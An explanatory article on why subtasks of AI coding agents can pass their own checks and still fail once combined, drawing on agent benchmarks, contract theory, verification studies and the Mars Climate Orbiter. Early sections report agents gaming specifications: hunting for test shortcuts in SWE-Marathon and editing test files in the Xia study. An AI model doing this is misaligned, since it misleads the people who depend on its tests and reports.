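# Why agent subtasks that pass their own checks can fail when combined

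## How long agent tasks are split, checked and joined

AI agents now take on programming jobs that last for hours, such as writing a whole application from a description. Developers, or the agents themselves, often divide such a job into subtasks, each with its own instructions and test of success. A person or an agent then joins the finished pieces into an assembled result, which can fail even when every piece has passed its test. This failure is called the integration gap. Most of the evidence about it comes from software, because anyone can run a finished program and see whether it works.

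### What a coding agent does, and why people split its work

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools for searching files, editing them and running commands. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. In a simple example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a user asks for a "like" button, and the agent reads the existing code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the result.

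An agent usually decides when it has finished, so the result depends heavily on the checks it runs. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had agents rebuild existing programs with the scoring tests hidden from them. On the hard tasks, a single agent tended to stop as soon as its own checks passed. GPT-5.6 Sol, working alone, stopped with a database tool that passed only 47% of the hidden tests. A later model in the same family, also working alone, reached 88% on that task.

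One reason to split a long task is that short steps are easier to check. A function that adds tax has a right answer for every price, but a task like "build an online shop" has no single obvious test.

Short steps may also give agents less opportunity for specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a test while missing its purpose. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, gives some reasons to expect this. An agent with hours to work has time to inspect test files and look for shortcuts, and several of the attempted exploits took 30 to 40 steps or more. Cheating also used only 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) as honest work on the same task. None of the exploits earned a reward.

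In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of length more directly. They gave agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests for single features, and held back tests that combined those features. For a database, the visible tests might check selecting, joining and grouping data separately, while a hidden test would require all three in one query. The difference between the visible and hidden test scores, taken at the 90th percentile, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though the fit was loose.

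This evidence for splitting is only suggestive, because neither study divided tasks to see whether gaming fell. Zhao and colleagues also count the whole difference as gaming, although an agent that honestly builds two features but fails to make them share data would produce the same difference. The visible tests in SpecBench closely resemble the checks people attach to subtasks, since each covers one feature. Splitting a task could therefore remove some opportunities to cheat but still leave the agent with tests that don't cover combinations of features.

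Splitting also lets several agents work at once. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the core of the Linux operating system.

The usual gain is much smaller. On randomly drawn tasks, Lyu and colleagues found that parallel helpers raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. Working in parallel doesn't reliably save time either. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three coding agents with and without parallel helpers on five benchmarks. Average running time was higher with helpers in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark.

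### How the pieces come back together

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a main agent starts a subagent by sending it a message that describes a job. The subagent works on the same files but keeps its own conversation, and it reports back when it finishes. It has to guess anything the message leaves out or find it in the files. The interface is the most important thing to include in the message. It covers everything one part must know about another to work with it, such as names, data formats, units, the order of calls and the handling of errors.

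Li and colleagues follow one run of another product, Kimi Code, in detail. The agent had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences. The main agent began with the common code: a reader for sequence files, a dispatcher to route commands, and a build script. After 17.5 minutes it handed 22 commands to 20 subagents. It told each subagent which files to write, gave it the shared interface, and instructed it to compare its output with that of the original program. This comparison is a local check, which tests one subtask's output without the other real parts.

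The main agent planned to join the commands and run final tests, but it waited for the whole batch to return, and the deadline passed before that happened. The program built successfully with some commands missing and passed 92 of 440 tests.

When agents work on separate copies of the code, a version-control tool such as Git merges their changes and reports a conflict where edited lines overlap. A merge without conflicts is called clean. Git compares text and does not run the program, so a clean merge is not evidence that the changes work together.

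Carlini's agents merged their own work, with no agent in charge. Each agent claimed a task by writing a text file to a shared folder. It then did the work in its own copy of the code, pulled in and merged the other agents' changes, pushed the result to the common copy and removed its claim. Conflicts were frequent, and the agents resolved them. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests and stricter enforcement for each new set of changes.

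UT Austin's course slides *Parallel subagents* recommend using a coordinator that launches only subtasks whose prerequisites are complete and requires each agent to show that its tests passed. The coordinator then merges the work in batches and reruns the system-level tests after each batch.

### Tests of the parts and tests of the whole

To illustrate the kinds of test, suppose a shop has three agents each build one part of a program that takes an order and emails an invoice. Part A reads an order of 19.99 euros and outputs 1999, the price in cents. Part B treats its input as a price in euros and adds 20% tax. Part C sends the invoice.

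A unit test runs one small piece of code by itself and compares the result with an expected value. The unit test for A supplies the order and expects 1999, the one for B supplies 100 and expects 120, and both pass.

Part C is harder to test alone, because it needs a mail server and nobody wants a test to email real customers. Its developer therefore uses a stand-in, which is anything that takes the place of a real dependency. Meszaros (2007), in *Test Double Patterns*, compares stand-ins to the stunt doubles of film and sorts them by what they do:

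- A stub returns answers fixed in advance. A temporary stub fills in for a part that is not yet available.
- A mock also checks how the code under test called it.
- A fake is a working but simplified version. Meszaros describes replacing a database with tables held in memory, which made a set of tests run 50 times faster.

Testing a part alone can also require a driver, which is code that calls the part as the rest of the system would. Anderson, Pezzè and Young's lecture slides show a module with the driver on one side and stubs on the other.

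A stand-in has to accept the same calls as the real component but doesn't have to behave exactly the same way. Meszaros therefore recommends running at least one test without the stand-in. In the shop, the stub mail server accepts every message, and C passes too.

An integration test runs two or more real parts together, for example by feeding the order to A and passing A's output to B. An end-to-end check tests the whole assembled result against the purpose of the original task, for example by placing an order for 19.99 euros and looking at the invoice that arrives.

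Professionals do not use terms such as "unit test" and "integration test" consistently. In *What Types of Automated Tests do Developers Write?*, Ivanković, Rimanić and colleagues (2025) asked three Google developers, each with more than a decade of experience, to sort 100 groups of tests into such categories. The developers agreed on so little that they gave up after discussing just under a quarter of the sample. One held that an integration test must check the exchange between units, while another thought it only had to execute several units. The broader meaning is more useful for studying integration gaps, since a test can expose a mismatch between two real parts even if it wasn't written to look for one.

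The practice goes back to the 1950s. In a 1956 talk, *Production of Large Computer Programs*, Benington explained how MIT's Lincoln Laboratory wrote the software for SAGE, an American air-defence system. The typical program he described had 100,000 instructions in 80 subprograms. Programmers first ran each subprogram alone, with an early kind of stand-in that simulated the relevant parts of the rest of the program. They called this parameter testing. In the next stage, assembly testing, they put the program together gradually and ran it on simulated inputs and later on live data.

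Benington warned that even perfect parameter testing, which tested the parts separately, would leave many system design errors for assembly testing to find. He therefore budgeted 20 person-years and 1,000 hours of computer time for parameter testing, and 30 person-years and 2,000 hours for assembly testing. Much of the difficulty came from shared data, because the subprograms had to coordinate their use of thousands of items in central tables. Where programs exchanged only well-defined blocks of data on tape or punched cards, separate groups could work on them with little contact. By 1964, programmers on NASA's Mercury project were calling tests of the separate parts "unit tests".

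### The integration gap

The gap has an exact definition. Suppose a task has a goal test G, and someone splits it into n subtasks. The subtasks yield parts P1 to Pn, with local checks C1 to Cn, and joining the parts gives the assembled result J. There is an integration gap when

C1(P1), C2(P2), …, Cn(Pn) all pass, and G(J) fails,

provided that each part meets its own specification and that G is itself a correct test of the task's purpose.

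In the shop, A passes B a price of 1999, in cents. B treats the number as euros, adds 20%, and hands the total to C, which bills the customer 2,398.80 euros instead of 23.99. All three local checks passed, but none of them tested B with a number from A. Separate checks can still be enough to ensure that the whole works if each part has a suitable contract, which states what the part assumes and what it guarantees in return.

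Carlini found a real case while testing the compiler. The test program compiled most of the Linux kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new one. If the kernel failed, the fault was somewhere in the files compiled with the new compiler, and agents could narrow it down. Even after this process, some pairs of files still failed together, although each file worked on its own.

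The definition excludes some failures of assembled programs. The seqtk run falls outside it because most of the subagents never finished, and a missing command cannot pass its local check. The condition on specifications also excludes a part that violates its own instructions, even if it passes a weak test. For example, if B added 2% tax when its instructions specified 20%, and its only test used a price of zero, B would pass, but the remedy would be a better unit test.

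Whether the fault is in one subtask or in the combination depends on how the specification is worded. If B's instructions had asked for a function that takes cents, B would be wrong. If they mention only "a price", A and B are each defensible alone, and the fault is the mismatch between them.

The end-to-end goal test can also be wrong. The exact total in the shop is 23.988 euros, which rounds to 23.99. If the test's author cut off the last digit instead of rounding, the test would expect 23.98 and reject a correct program.

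Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, take two changes to the same program and run the same set of tests on each change alone and on the two merged. They count the tests that fail only when the changes are merged. Each change must also pass the tests for its own task.

Xia and colleagues' first grading procedure produced false gaps between how changes scored alone and how they scored when merged. It ran each change alone against only its own task's tests, but ran the merged program against both tasks' tests. A change that broke the other task's tests on its own therefore looked sound until the merge. Some agents had also edited the test files. After Xia and colleagues discarded those edits and ran the same tests on the separate changes and the merged program, nearly all the apparent gaps disappeared from their sample of past changes to Django, a web framework.

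This method suits changes to a program that already works, because the full set of tests can run with only one change in place. It does not transfer directly to a program built from scratch. Part A alone cannot produce an invoice, so the only way to judge it separately is against its own specification.

The confusion of cents and euros is an example of a mismatched interface, where two parts handle the data passed between them in incompatible ways. Assumptions would conflict if one agent changed A to include tax in its prices while another, working from the older code, wrote B to add tax. The customer would then pay tax twice. A connection would be missing if A, B and C all worked but no subtask covered passing B's total to C, so no invoice went out. A stand-in would hide a fault if C's instructions omitted a password that the real mail server required but the stub did not. C would then pass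 its check and fail on its first real order.

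## When correct parts guarantee a correct whole

If every part has a contract, four conditions together ensure that the assembled result meets its goal:

- Each part delivers its guarantee whenever its assumptions hold.
- The assumptions of each part follow from the guarantees of the other parts and from facts about the outside world.
- The guarantees together imply the goal of the original task.
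- The parts affect one another only through their interfaces.

A local check can show that one part meets its guarantee. The remaining conditions concern how the parts relate, so checking them requires comparing the parts' contracts or examining several parts together.

Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, worked out when this kind of argument is valid. They call everything outside a part its environment, which includes the other parts as well as the outside world. Suppose part i guarantees Mi as long as its environment satisfies an assumption Ei, and the whole should guarantee M as long as the outside world satisfies E. Their Composition Principle then has three requirements:

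1. M1, M2, …, Mn together imply M.
2. E and M1, M2, …, Mn together imply every Ei.
3. Every part guarantees Mi under Ei.

Interference isn't listed separately here because it falls under the assumptions. If another part could overwrite a file that part i uses, Ei has to rule this out, and the other parts' guarantees have to imply that the overwrite won't happen. An informal contract can easily omit such details, so it is worth listing interference separately in one.

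### A two-part example

The logic is easiest to follow when one part finishes before the next begins. In a notation that goes back to the computer scientist Tony Hoare, {P} A {Q} means that if P is true when program A starts, then Q is true when A finishes. For two programs that run in sequence, the rule is:

P ⇒ P1, {P1} A {Q1}, Q1 ⇒ P2, {P2} B {Q2}, Q2 ⇒ Q

therefore {P} A; B {Q}

The arrow means "implies". Take the online shop again, with part B now written to accept cents. Let p be the price on the order in euros, x the number that A outputs, and y the number that B outputs. The statements in the rule become:

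- P and P1: p is zero or more and has at most two decimal places.
- Q1: x = 100p, so x is the price in cents.
- P2: x = 100p.
- Q2: y = 120p, rounded to the nearest whole number.
- Q: y is the price plus 20% tax, to the nearest cent.

For an order of 19.99 euros, A outputs 1999 and B outputs 2399, which is 23.99 euros. The same argument applies to every other permitted price, and it doesn't require running A and B together.

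Each link can fail separately. Part A might not deliver its guarantee. Most programming languages store 19.99 as a binary number slightly below 19.99, and multiplying it by 100 gives 1998.9999999999998. If A drops the decimals instead of rounding, it outputs 1998, not 1999. A test with a price of 20 euros would miss this fault.

In the original shop, B expects euros, so P2 is x = p. That doesn't follow from Q1, which is x = 100p, unless the price is zero, so the combination fails even though A and B both satisfy their contracts. A reader could find the mismatch by comparing Q1 with P2, without looking at any code, but only if the contracts mention units. If P2 requires only that x is a price, Q1 seems to imply it. Researchers have tested how agents perform when specifications omit such details.

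The guarantees can also fail to cover the whole goal. Suppose the shop's owner wanted the total to include delivery. No contract mentions delivery, so Q2 does not imply Q, even though A and B are correct and fit together.

Finally, something might interfere between the two steps. Suppose A stores x in a temporary file for B to read, and the shop handles two orders at once. A writes 1999 for one customer, a second copy of A overwrites it with 500 for another, and B bills the first customer for the wrong order. The rule for programs in sequence does not apply because it assumes that nothing else runs between A and B.

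*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives a mathematical example of interference. Two processes find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b, by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. One process changes only a, and the other changes only b. In the simplest version, each process compares and subtracts in a single uninterrupted step. In a more realistic version, the process for a first copies b and then compares a with the copy.

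Suppose a is 12 and b is 8, and something lowers b to 6 just after the process copies b. The process subtracts 8 and leaves a at 4, where the single-step version would have left it at 6. The process is therefore correct only if b does not change while a is larger. The other process changes b only when b is larger, so the two are safe together.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A program can work even when its contracts don't fit together. For example, B's contract may require a price below 1,000 euros while B's code handles any price. In that case the program works, but nobody can prove this from the contracts alone.

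### Circular assumptions

The two processes that compute the divisor rely on each other, as do many parts of ordinary programs. This makes the argument circular, because each part's guarantee depends on an assumption that holds only if the other part keeps its guarantee. Abadi and Lamport acknowledge this circularity in their 1993 paper and show that the conclusion can still be valid.

Their simplest example, from 1995, has two variables, c and d, which both start at 0. One process repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. Consider these two contracts:

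- c is always 0, assuming that d is always 0.
- d is always 0, assuming that c is always 0.

Both processes meet their contracts, and together they do keep c and d at 0. If we replace "always 0" with "eventually 1", both processes still meet their contracts, because each would copy a 1 if the other variable ever became 1. The circular argument would then imply that both variables eventually become 1, but they stay at 0 forever.

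The contracts differ in when they can fail. c stops being 0 only if its process writes another value at a particular moment. If d is still 0 then, the process has broken its guarantee while its assumption held, which its contract forbids. The same goes for d, so neither variable can be the first to change. This argument doesn't work for "eventually 1", because there is no moment at which a process that does nothing has clearly failed.

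A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, and a liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens. Abadi and Lamport proved that circular reasoning is sound, under some technical conditions, if the assumptions about the environment are safety properties. The guarantees may include liveness properties, and in practice they need to, since a program that does nothing satisfies every safety property.

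The wording of the contract matters too. In 1993 Abadi and Lamport wrote contracts in the form "E implies M", judged over a whole run of the system. A part could then break its guarantee, M, and still satisfy the contract if its environment later broke the assumption, E. In the 1995 paper, they adopted a stricter rule, under which M must remain true at least one step longer than E.

Splitting a task can easily produce circular waiting. Suppose one agent writes an order part that confirms an order once payment arrives, and another writes a payment part that takes payment once the order is confirmed. Each part passes a test in which a stub supplies the other part's message. When the two parts are combined, each waits forever for the other's message.

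Deadlines can expose this fault because a part misses a deadline at a particular moment. Suppose each part's contract requires it to send its message by noon, assuming the other part's message arrives by noon. Under the stricter rule, a part may miss its deadline only after the other has missed its own. A part that simply waits for the other's message would miss its deadline at the same moment as the other, so it violates its contract. A local test with a stub that stays silent until noon would reveal this.

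### Adequate tests of the parts

All of this assumes that each part meets its guarantee for every permitted input. A proof can establish that, but a test tries only some inputs. In the 1980s the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker proposed axioms for judging rules that define when a set of tests is adequate. Under one of them, the anticomposition axiom, tests that are adequate for the parts may not be adequate for the whole.

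For some programs P and Q, a set of tests T is adequate for P, and the outputs P produces on T are adequate tests for Q, but T is not adequate for P followed by Q. Unrealistic test data can't explain this, because Q is tested on real output from P.

One reason parts can pass their tests but fail together is that the tests may not cover every combination of branches. Suppose program P either applies a coupon to an order or leaves the price alone, and program Q either adds tax or exempts an export. Two tests, a domestic order with a coupon and an export without one, run every branch of both programs. But the combined program has four routes, and neither test covers an export with a coupon. If ten such parts ran in sequence, two tests could still run every branch, but there would be 1,024 routes.

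Branch coverage, a common measure of testing, requires only that each branch run at least once. The two tests meet this requirement for the whole shop as well, so a team can report full branch coverage of an assembled program without having tried a combination that fails.

Weyuker's antidecomposition axiom covers the opposite direction, where tests that are adequate for a whole program need not be adequate for a part of it. For instance, the shop's tests might never send part B a price of zero, so they give little assurance to someone who reuses B in a program with free samples.

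### Contracts written by language models

Agents can rely on local checks only if someone writes contracts that fit together. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can write such contracts. Its benchmark, DafnyCOMP, uses Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier. In Dafny, a "requires" clause states what a function assumes, and an "ensures" clause states what it guarantees.

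Xu and colleagues began with 1,847 functions from a collection of programming exercises and joined them in chains of two to five, so that the output of each function became the input of the next. This gave 1,200 working Python programs. Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into Dafny, with up to ten rounds of corrections, and 564 passed the verifier. They kept 300 of these, removed the contracts and asked 13 models to restore them.

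Almost none of the restored programs passed. The first version of the paper reports an average of 3.69% and a best score of 7%, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight attempts at each program. That average looks too high, because the eight-attempt scores the paper lists for the 13 models average about 1.3%. In the final version, which Xu and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, the benchmark has 400 programs, including 100 whose functions call one another in more complicated patterns than a chain. The best model in this version solves 2% of the chains in eight attempts, and most solve less than 1%.

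One of their examples shows how a single weak guarantee breaks a chain. A function called digitSum adds up the digits of a number, so 472 gives 13. Its code can never return a negative result. Suppose a model omits the guarantee that the result is at least zero, and the next function in the chain requires an input of at least zero. The verifier has to show that

(nothing known about x) ⇒ x ≥ 0,

which is false. It doesn't look inside digitSum to discover that the result is never negative, because it relies on the contracts of the functions being called. Verification of the program fails, although the program itself would run correctly.

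Xu and colleagues classified 900 failures. Contracts that were too weak, too strong or inconsistent across functions accounted for 39.2%, including the digitSum failure. In another 21.7%, the code contradicted its own specification or proof. For example, one model asserted that 0 is at least 1. Failures of step-by-step reasoning about loops and recursion made up 14.1%, and the rest were syntax errors, timeouts and other problems. Many of these failures could therefore have happened inside a single function.

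The "92% performance gap" advertised on DafnyCOMP's project page is the difference between the share of outputs with valid syntax (95.67%) and the share that passed verification (3.69%), so it does not compare parts with wholes. A more relevant comparison is with earlier benchmarks of single functions, where models passed at least 58% of the time. Even there, composition is not the only difference, because the programs in DafnyCOMP also need about 3.5 times as many annotations and the models have to restore different parts of them. A cleaner experiment would test a model on the same functions separately and in chains.

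At every call, Dafny checks that the caller satisfies the "requires" clause of the function it calls, so if each function passes, the contracts fit. Ordinary unit tests leave out this comparison between neighbouring contracts. The models mostly failed to write contracts that could pass Dafny's local checks, so these failures are not integration gaps in the strict sense either.

The scores also come from 2024 and 2025 models, and newer systems are much better at work on single functions. On DafnyBench, one of the earlier benchmarks, the best result in the comparison by Xu and colleagues was 67.8%, while *AxDafny* (Breen and colleagues, 2026) reached 92.7%.

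Newer benchmarks have also moved to whole programs. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) asks models for proofs inside large existing projects. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) had agents write both the code and the proofs for 43 multi-file programs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. People supplied the 2,705 specifications. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 programs.

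Some drop is inevitable when success requires every proof. The programs average 63 specifications. If each specification had an independent 87.3% chance of success, an agent would complete an average-sized program about once in 5,000 attempts. Completing 27 means the failures were concentrated in certain programs. Ye and colleagues found that the missing proofs often depended on the same few undiscovered facts about the program, so missing one fact could block many proofs.

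Many of these specifications involve more than one function. In a sample bank program, one specification requires a new account to have a balance of zero. Its proof involves the functions that create an account, check whether it exists and read its balance. Agents sometimes rewrote one function and broke proofs elsewhere. About a third of the best agent's remaining specifications failed because the code or proofs did not build.

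However, repeated calls to one function and definitions that the agent had to unfold caused more difficulty than crossing a boundary between modules. Specifications that referred to several functions or to another module were only slightly harder than others in the same program. This is evidence against Xu and colleagues' suggestion that DafnyCOMP exposed a fixed inability to reason across functions. But an important difference is that Vero's agents were given their specifications, while DafnyCOMP's models had to write them.

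Human-written specifications can be faulty too. Vero accepts a proof that each specification in a group can be satisfied alone but that no program can satisfy them all. The shop would have this problem if one specification required the total to be exactly 1.2 times the price and another required it to be a whole number of cents. A program can easily satisfy either one, but not both when the price is 19.99 euros, because the total would be 23.988 euros.

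When newer models write their own contracts, a common danger is that the contracts specify too little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating Dafny programs. On one set of short exercises, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no "ensures" clause. The verifier had confirmed properties such as termination, but it had no general statement of what these programs should compute to check them against. The examples in the prompt also lacked "ensures" clauses, so the result reflects the method at least as much as the model.

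A contract clause can be present but too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, with a contract that requires only a result of zero or more. A program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. They also built a system that requires a guarantee tied to a separate specification. On two benchmarks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. They treat this as a rough measure of weak specifications, because a test can fail for other reasons.

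### Faults at the edges of a proof

Experts who write their own proofs run into similar trouble. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. Each system's developers had produced machine-checked proofs of its central protocol. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading the code and running it with unreliable networks and disks.

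A search of more than eight months found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven involved the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and operating system. Two were in specifications and three were in the verification tools.

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from a false assumption about the surroundings. For example, Verdi's server treated the data from a single network read as a client's whole request. The network protocol, TCP, can deliver a request in pieces, and the server crashed when it tried to decode an incomplete one.

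Chapar relied on an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, which can deliver the same packet twice. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a case in which a client writes "NA" and then replaces it with "Request". A second client reads "Request" and writes "Reply" elsewhere. The network then delivers the "NA" packet again, and the server applies it as if it were new. A third client can now read the reply but not the request that prompted it. Detecting duplicate messages is a standard example in the end-to-end argument, a design principle that places such checks in the application because lower layers can't do them completely.

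Another fault involved memory use, which no contract covered. One function, which Verdi's developers had generated from proved code, returned correct results but used more memory as its input grew. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function exhausted the memory available to it and crashed the server that was trying to help the lagging one catch up.

IronFleet's code recognised repeated requests and processed each only once, but its specification was incomplete and did not require this. An application built on IronFleet might well have depended on this feature. Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that their definition of correctness did not include this property, and they added a comment saying so.

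Sixteen bugs in three prototypes can't show how common such faults are, and the study excluded bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier. Still, the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs among the known bugs in mature systems without proofs. IronFleet, which had the least unproved code of the three prototypes, had no shim-layer bugs.

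The code at these borders was typically a few hundred lines long, so Fonseca and colleagues built tests for it that duplicate and reorder packets, interrupt writes to disk and simulate operating system errors. Another tool disables parts of the proved code and reruns the verifier. If the proof still passes, the specification may not cover what the missing code did. Together, the tests and this tool detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

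## Parts that disagree about shared data and functions

Confusing cents with euros, as in the online shop, is one kind of interface mismatch. Some kinds stop a program from compiling, while others produce a plausible wrong answer.

### What a type checker catches

A type checker reads code without running it and checks that each piece passes the others the kinds of value they expect. If a programmer declares that a function takes a number and other code passes it a list, the type checker reports an error. Compilers for languages such as Java and Rust do this automatically. Python programmers have to run a separate tool, which is thorough only where they have declared types.

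| What disagrees | Example from the shop | Does a type checker catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type or structure | A outputs a list of prices, and B expects one price | Yes, if both sides declare their types |
| Field names | A stores the price as "total", and B looks for "amount" | Yes for declared fields, but usually not for names written as text |
| Units | A outputs cents, and B expects euros | No, unless the types include units |
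| Function signature (a function's name, inputs and output) | B's tax function needs a price and a country, and A supplies only a price | Usually |
| Order of calls | C sends an invoice before logging in to the mail server | Rarely |
| Error behaviour | B returns 0 for an unknown country, and C expects an error message | Sometimes |

Whether a type checker can catch a caller that mishandles failure depends on how the function signals it. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that looks up a user's profile and returns None, Python's marker for "no value", if the user doesn't exist. If the function's declared type includes None, a type checker can warn about a caller that ignores this case. If the function returned an empty profile instead, the types would match and the checker would give no warning.

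Type checkers also need to see both sides of an interface. Traub, in *My 8 Agents Wrote Perfect Components*, describes a project where they couldn't. Traub, who works for Amazon Web Services (AWS), had eight agents build a web application in parallel, including its cloud infrastructure, a Java backend and a website. All the code compiled, but the pieces didn't fit together:

- The database had columns called "passenger_id" and "full_name", but the Java code looked for "id" and "name", so the backend crashed on starting.
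- The infrastructure accepted requests at "/approve", and the Java code sent them to "/voucher/approve".
- One service required four fields in each request and received three.
- Three systems stored the same user's identifier with the prefix "pax-", with "PAX-" and with no prefix, so no lookup succeeded.
- A service replied in JSON, a common data format, but the Java code tried to read the reply as XML, a different format. It found no status in any reply and reported every item as missing.
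- Twelve settings had one name in the part that saved them and another in the part that read them.

In each case the data passed through a database, a network request or a stored setting, so the Java compiler could not check what was on the other side. Some errors also hid others. For example, the missing field would cause a problem only after someone corrected the address.

Traub found the 17 errors before putting the application online, by asking another agent to follow a user's request from login through every component. Traub reports that this review found every bug, but the list of bugs comes from the review itself, so any it missed wouldn't be on the list. This is also an anecdote about one project, and twelve of the errors are of the same kind.

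Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, tried to measure how many such faults escape ordinary checks. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, write 336 changes to ten open-source projects. Their detection tool found 67 faults, and type checkers, tests and security scanners missed 65 of them.

Mothukuri and Parizi designed many of their detectors specifically for faults that existing tools miss, so the 97% does not measure the share of all mismatches that escape. Only 18 of the 67 were in their category for disagreements between files, such as a field named "user_name" in one file but read as "username" in another. Many of the others were faults within a single function, such as a route through the code that never returns the promised value.

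### The Mars Climate Orbiter

The best-known unit mismatch led to the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels, which gradually built up momentum. It fired small thrusters to slow the wheels, and each firing also pushed the orbiter slightly off course. A ground program, SM_FORCES, calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file, which navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used to work out the spacecraft's path.

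According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the written interface specification required newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES produced pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so a push of 10 pound-seconds is 44.5 newton-seconds. The file listed that push as 10. The navigation software read this as 10 newton-seconds, so it underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45.

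The firings were also 10 to 14 times as frequent as the navigators expected, because sunlight on the orbiter's asymmetrical solar array kept adding momentum. The errors built up over the nine-month flight. NASA had planned for the orbiter to pass 226 km above Mars at its closest, but later calculations put its actual altitude at 57 km. The orbiter could not have survived below about 80 km, and NASA lost contact with it on 23 September 1999.

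The same file also had formatting errors that made it unusable, so engineers spent the first four months of the flight fixing them. The unit error remained after these repairs because the numbers in the file still looked ordinary.

In April 1999, within about a week of starting to use the corrected file, navigators noticed that it seemed to underestimate the pushes. But they could measure the spacecraft's speed only along the line between it and Earth, and most of each push was at right angles to that line. The orbiter's own software also calculated the speed changes, in the correct units, and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. Comparing the two sets of figures early on might have exposed the mistake.

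A type checker would not have helped, because the correct and incorrect values were both plain numbers. Some languages, such as F#, let programmers attach units to numbers and will reject calculations that mix units. Even then, a program that writes only the number to a file loses the unit.

SM_FORCES violated its written specification, so the orbiter was not strictly a case of an integration gap. A local check could have caught the error by supplying a firing of known size and comparing the output with the correct value in newton-seconds. NASA's investigators found that the developers had not used the specification properly in testing, and that the program was apparently never tested end to end. In a NASA safety message (2009), Tom Gavin of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory emphasised the missing end-to-end check, arguing that people will always make errors and that the real problem was that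 nobody looked at the whole system and found this one.

### Two agents write one class

The orbiter's specification stated which units to use, but specifications often leave shared details undefined. A 2026 experiment tested what happens as specifications become vaguer. In each of its 51 tasks, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote a Python class, which is a set of functions (called methods) that work on shared data. In one task, the class stores students and their scores, and its methods add a student, record a score, calculate an average and so on.

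Either one agent wrote the whole class, or two agents each wrote some of the methods without seeing the other's code. The researcher also told one of the two agents to store collections as lists, which keep items in order, and the other to use dictionaries, which store each item under a key such as a student's name. The two need different code. For instance, the usual command for adding an item to a list causes an error on a dictionary.

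The specifications had four levels of detail. The fullest one for the student class names the variable that holds the students, shows that it is a dictionary and gives an example of its contents. The barest has only the names and inputs of the methods. The scores are the average percentage of tests passed:

| Specification | One agent | Two agents | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
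| Full descriptions | 88.6% | 58.2% | 30.4 |
| Less detail | 77.8% | 43.0% | 34.8 |
| Still less detail | 66.0% | 36.5% | 29.5 |
| Signatures only | 55.8% | 24.6% | 31.2 |

Vague specifications also hurt the single agent. From the most to the least detailed specification, its score fell 32.8 points and the pair's fell 33.6, so the gap between their scores hardly changed. But the pair lost a larger share of its score, more than half, compared with just over a third for the single agent.

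Some of the loss comes from missing details in the specification rather than from dividing the work. In the full specification for the student class, the method for a student's average returns a number or None. One agent that lacked this description returned 0 for a student with no scores. A single agent doing all the work without the description could easily make the same guess.

A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed a similar pattern over three runs, with differences of 25.5 to 38.8 points.

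The two agents had another disadvantage, because only the single agent could see the class's constructor, the code that sets up its data when a program starts using it. For the student class, the constructor shows that the students go in a dictionary. A follow-up experiment on 50 tasks therefore showed the constructor to both the single agent and the pair, or hid it from both. Averaged over the four levels of detail, the scores were:

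| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

With the constructor visible, two agents scored 15.7 points lower than one, a difference the researcher calls the coordination cost. Hiding the constructor from a single agent lowered its score by 11.2 points, the effect of missing information. Using two agents and hiding the constructor lowered the score by 31.1 points, about 4 more than the sum of the separate drops. Using two agents had the larger effect in either order of comparison, since it lowered the score by 19.8 points when the constructor was already hidden, and hiding the constructor from the pair lowered their score by 15.3.

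However, the coordination cost includes the effect of the planted preferences. The two agents kept their opposing instructions even when they could see the constructor, while the single agent had none. An agent told to use lists may write list code even when it can see that the data is in a dictionary. The experiment would have needed two agents without these preferences, or a single agent with one of them, to isolate the effect of dividing the work.

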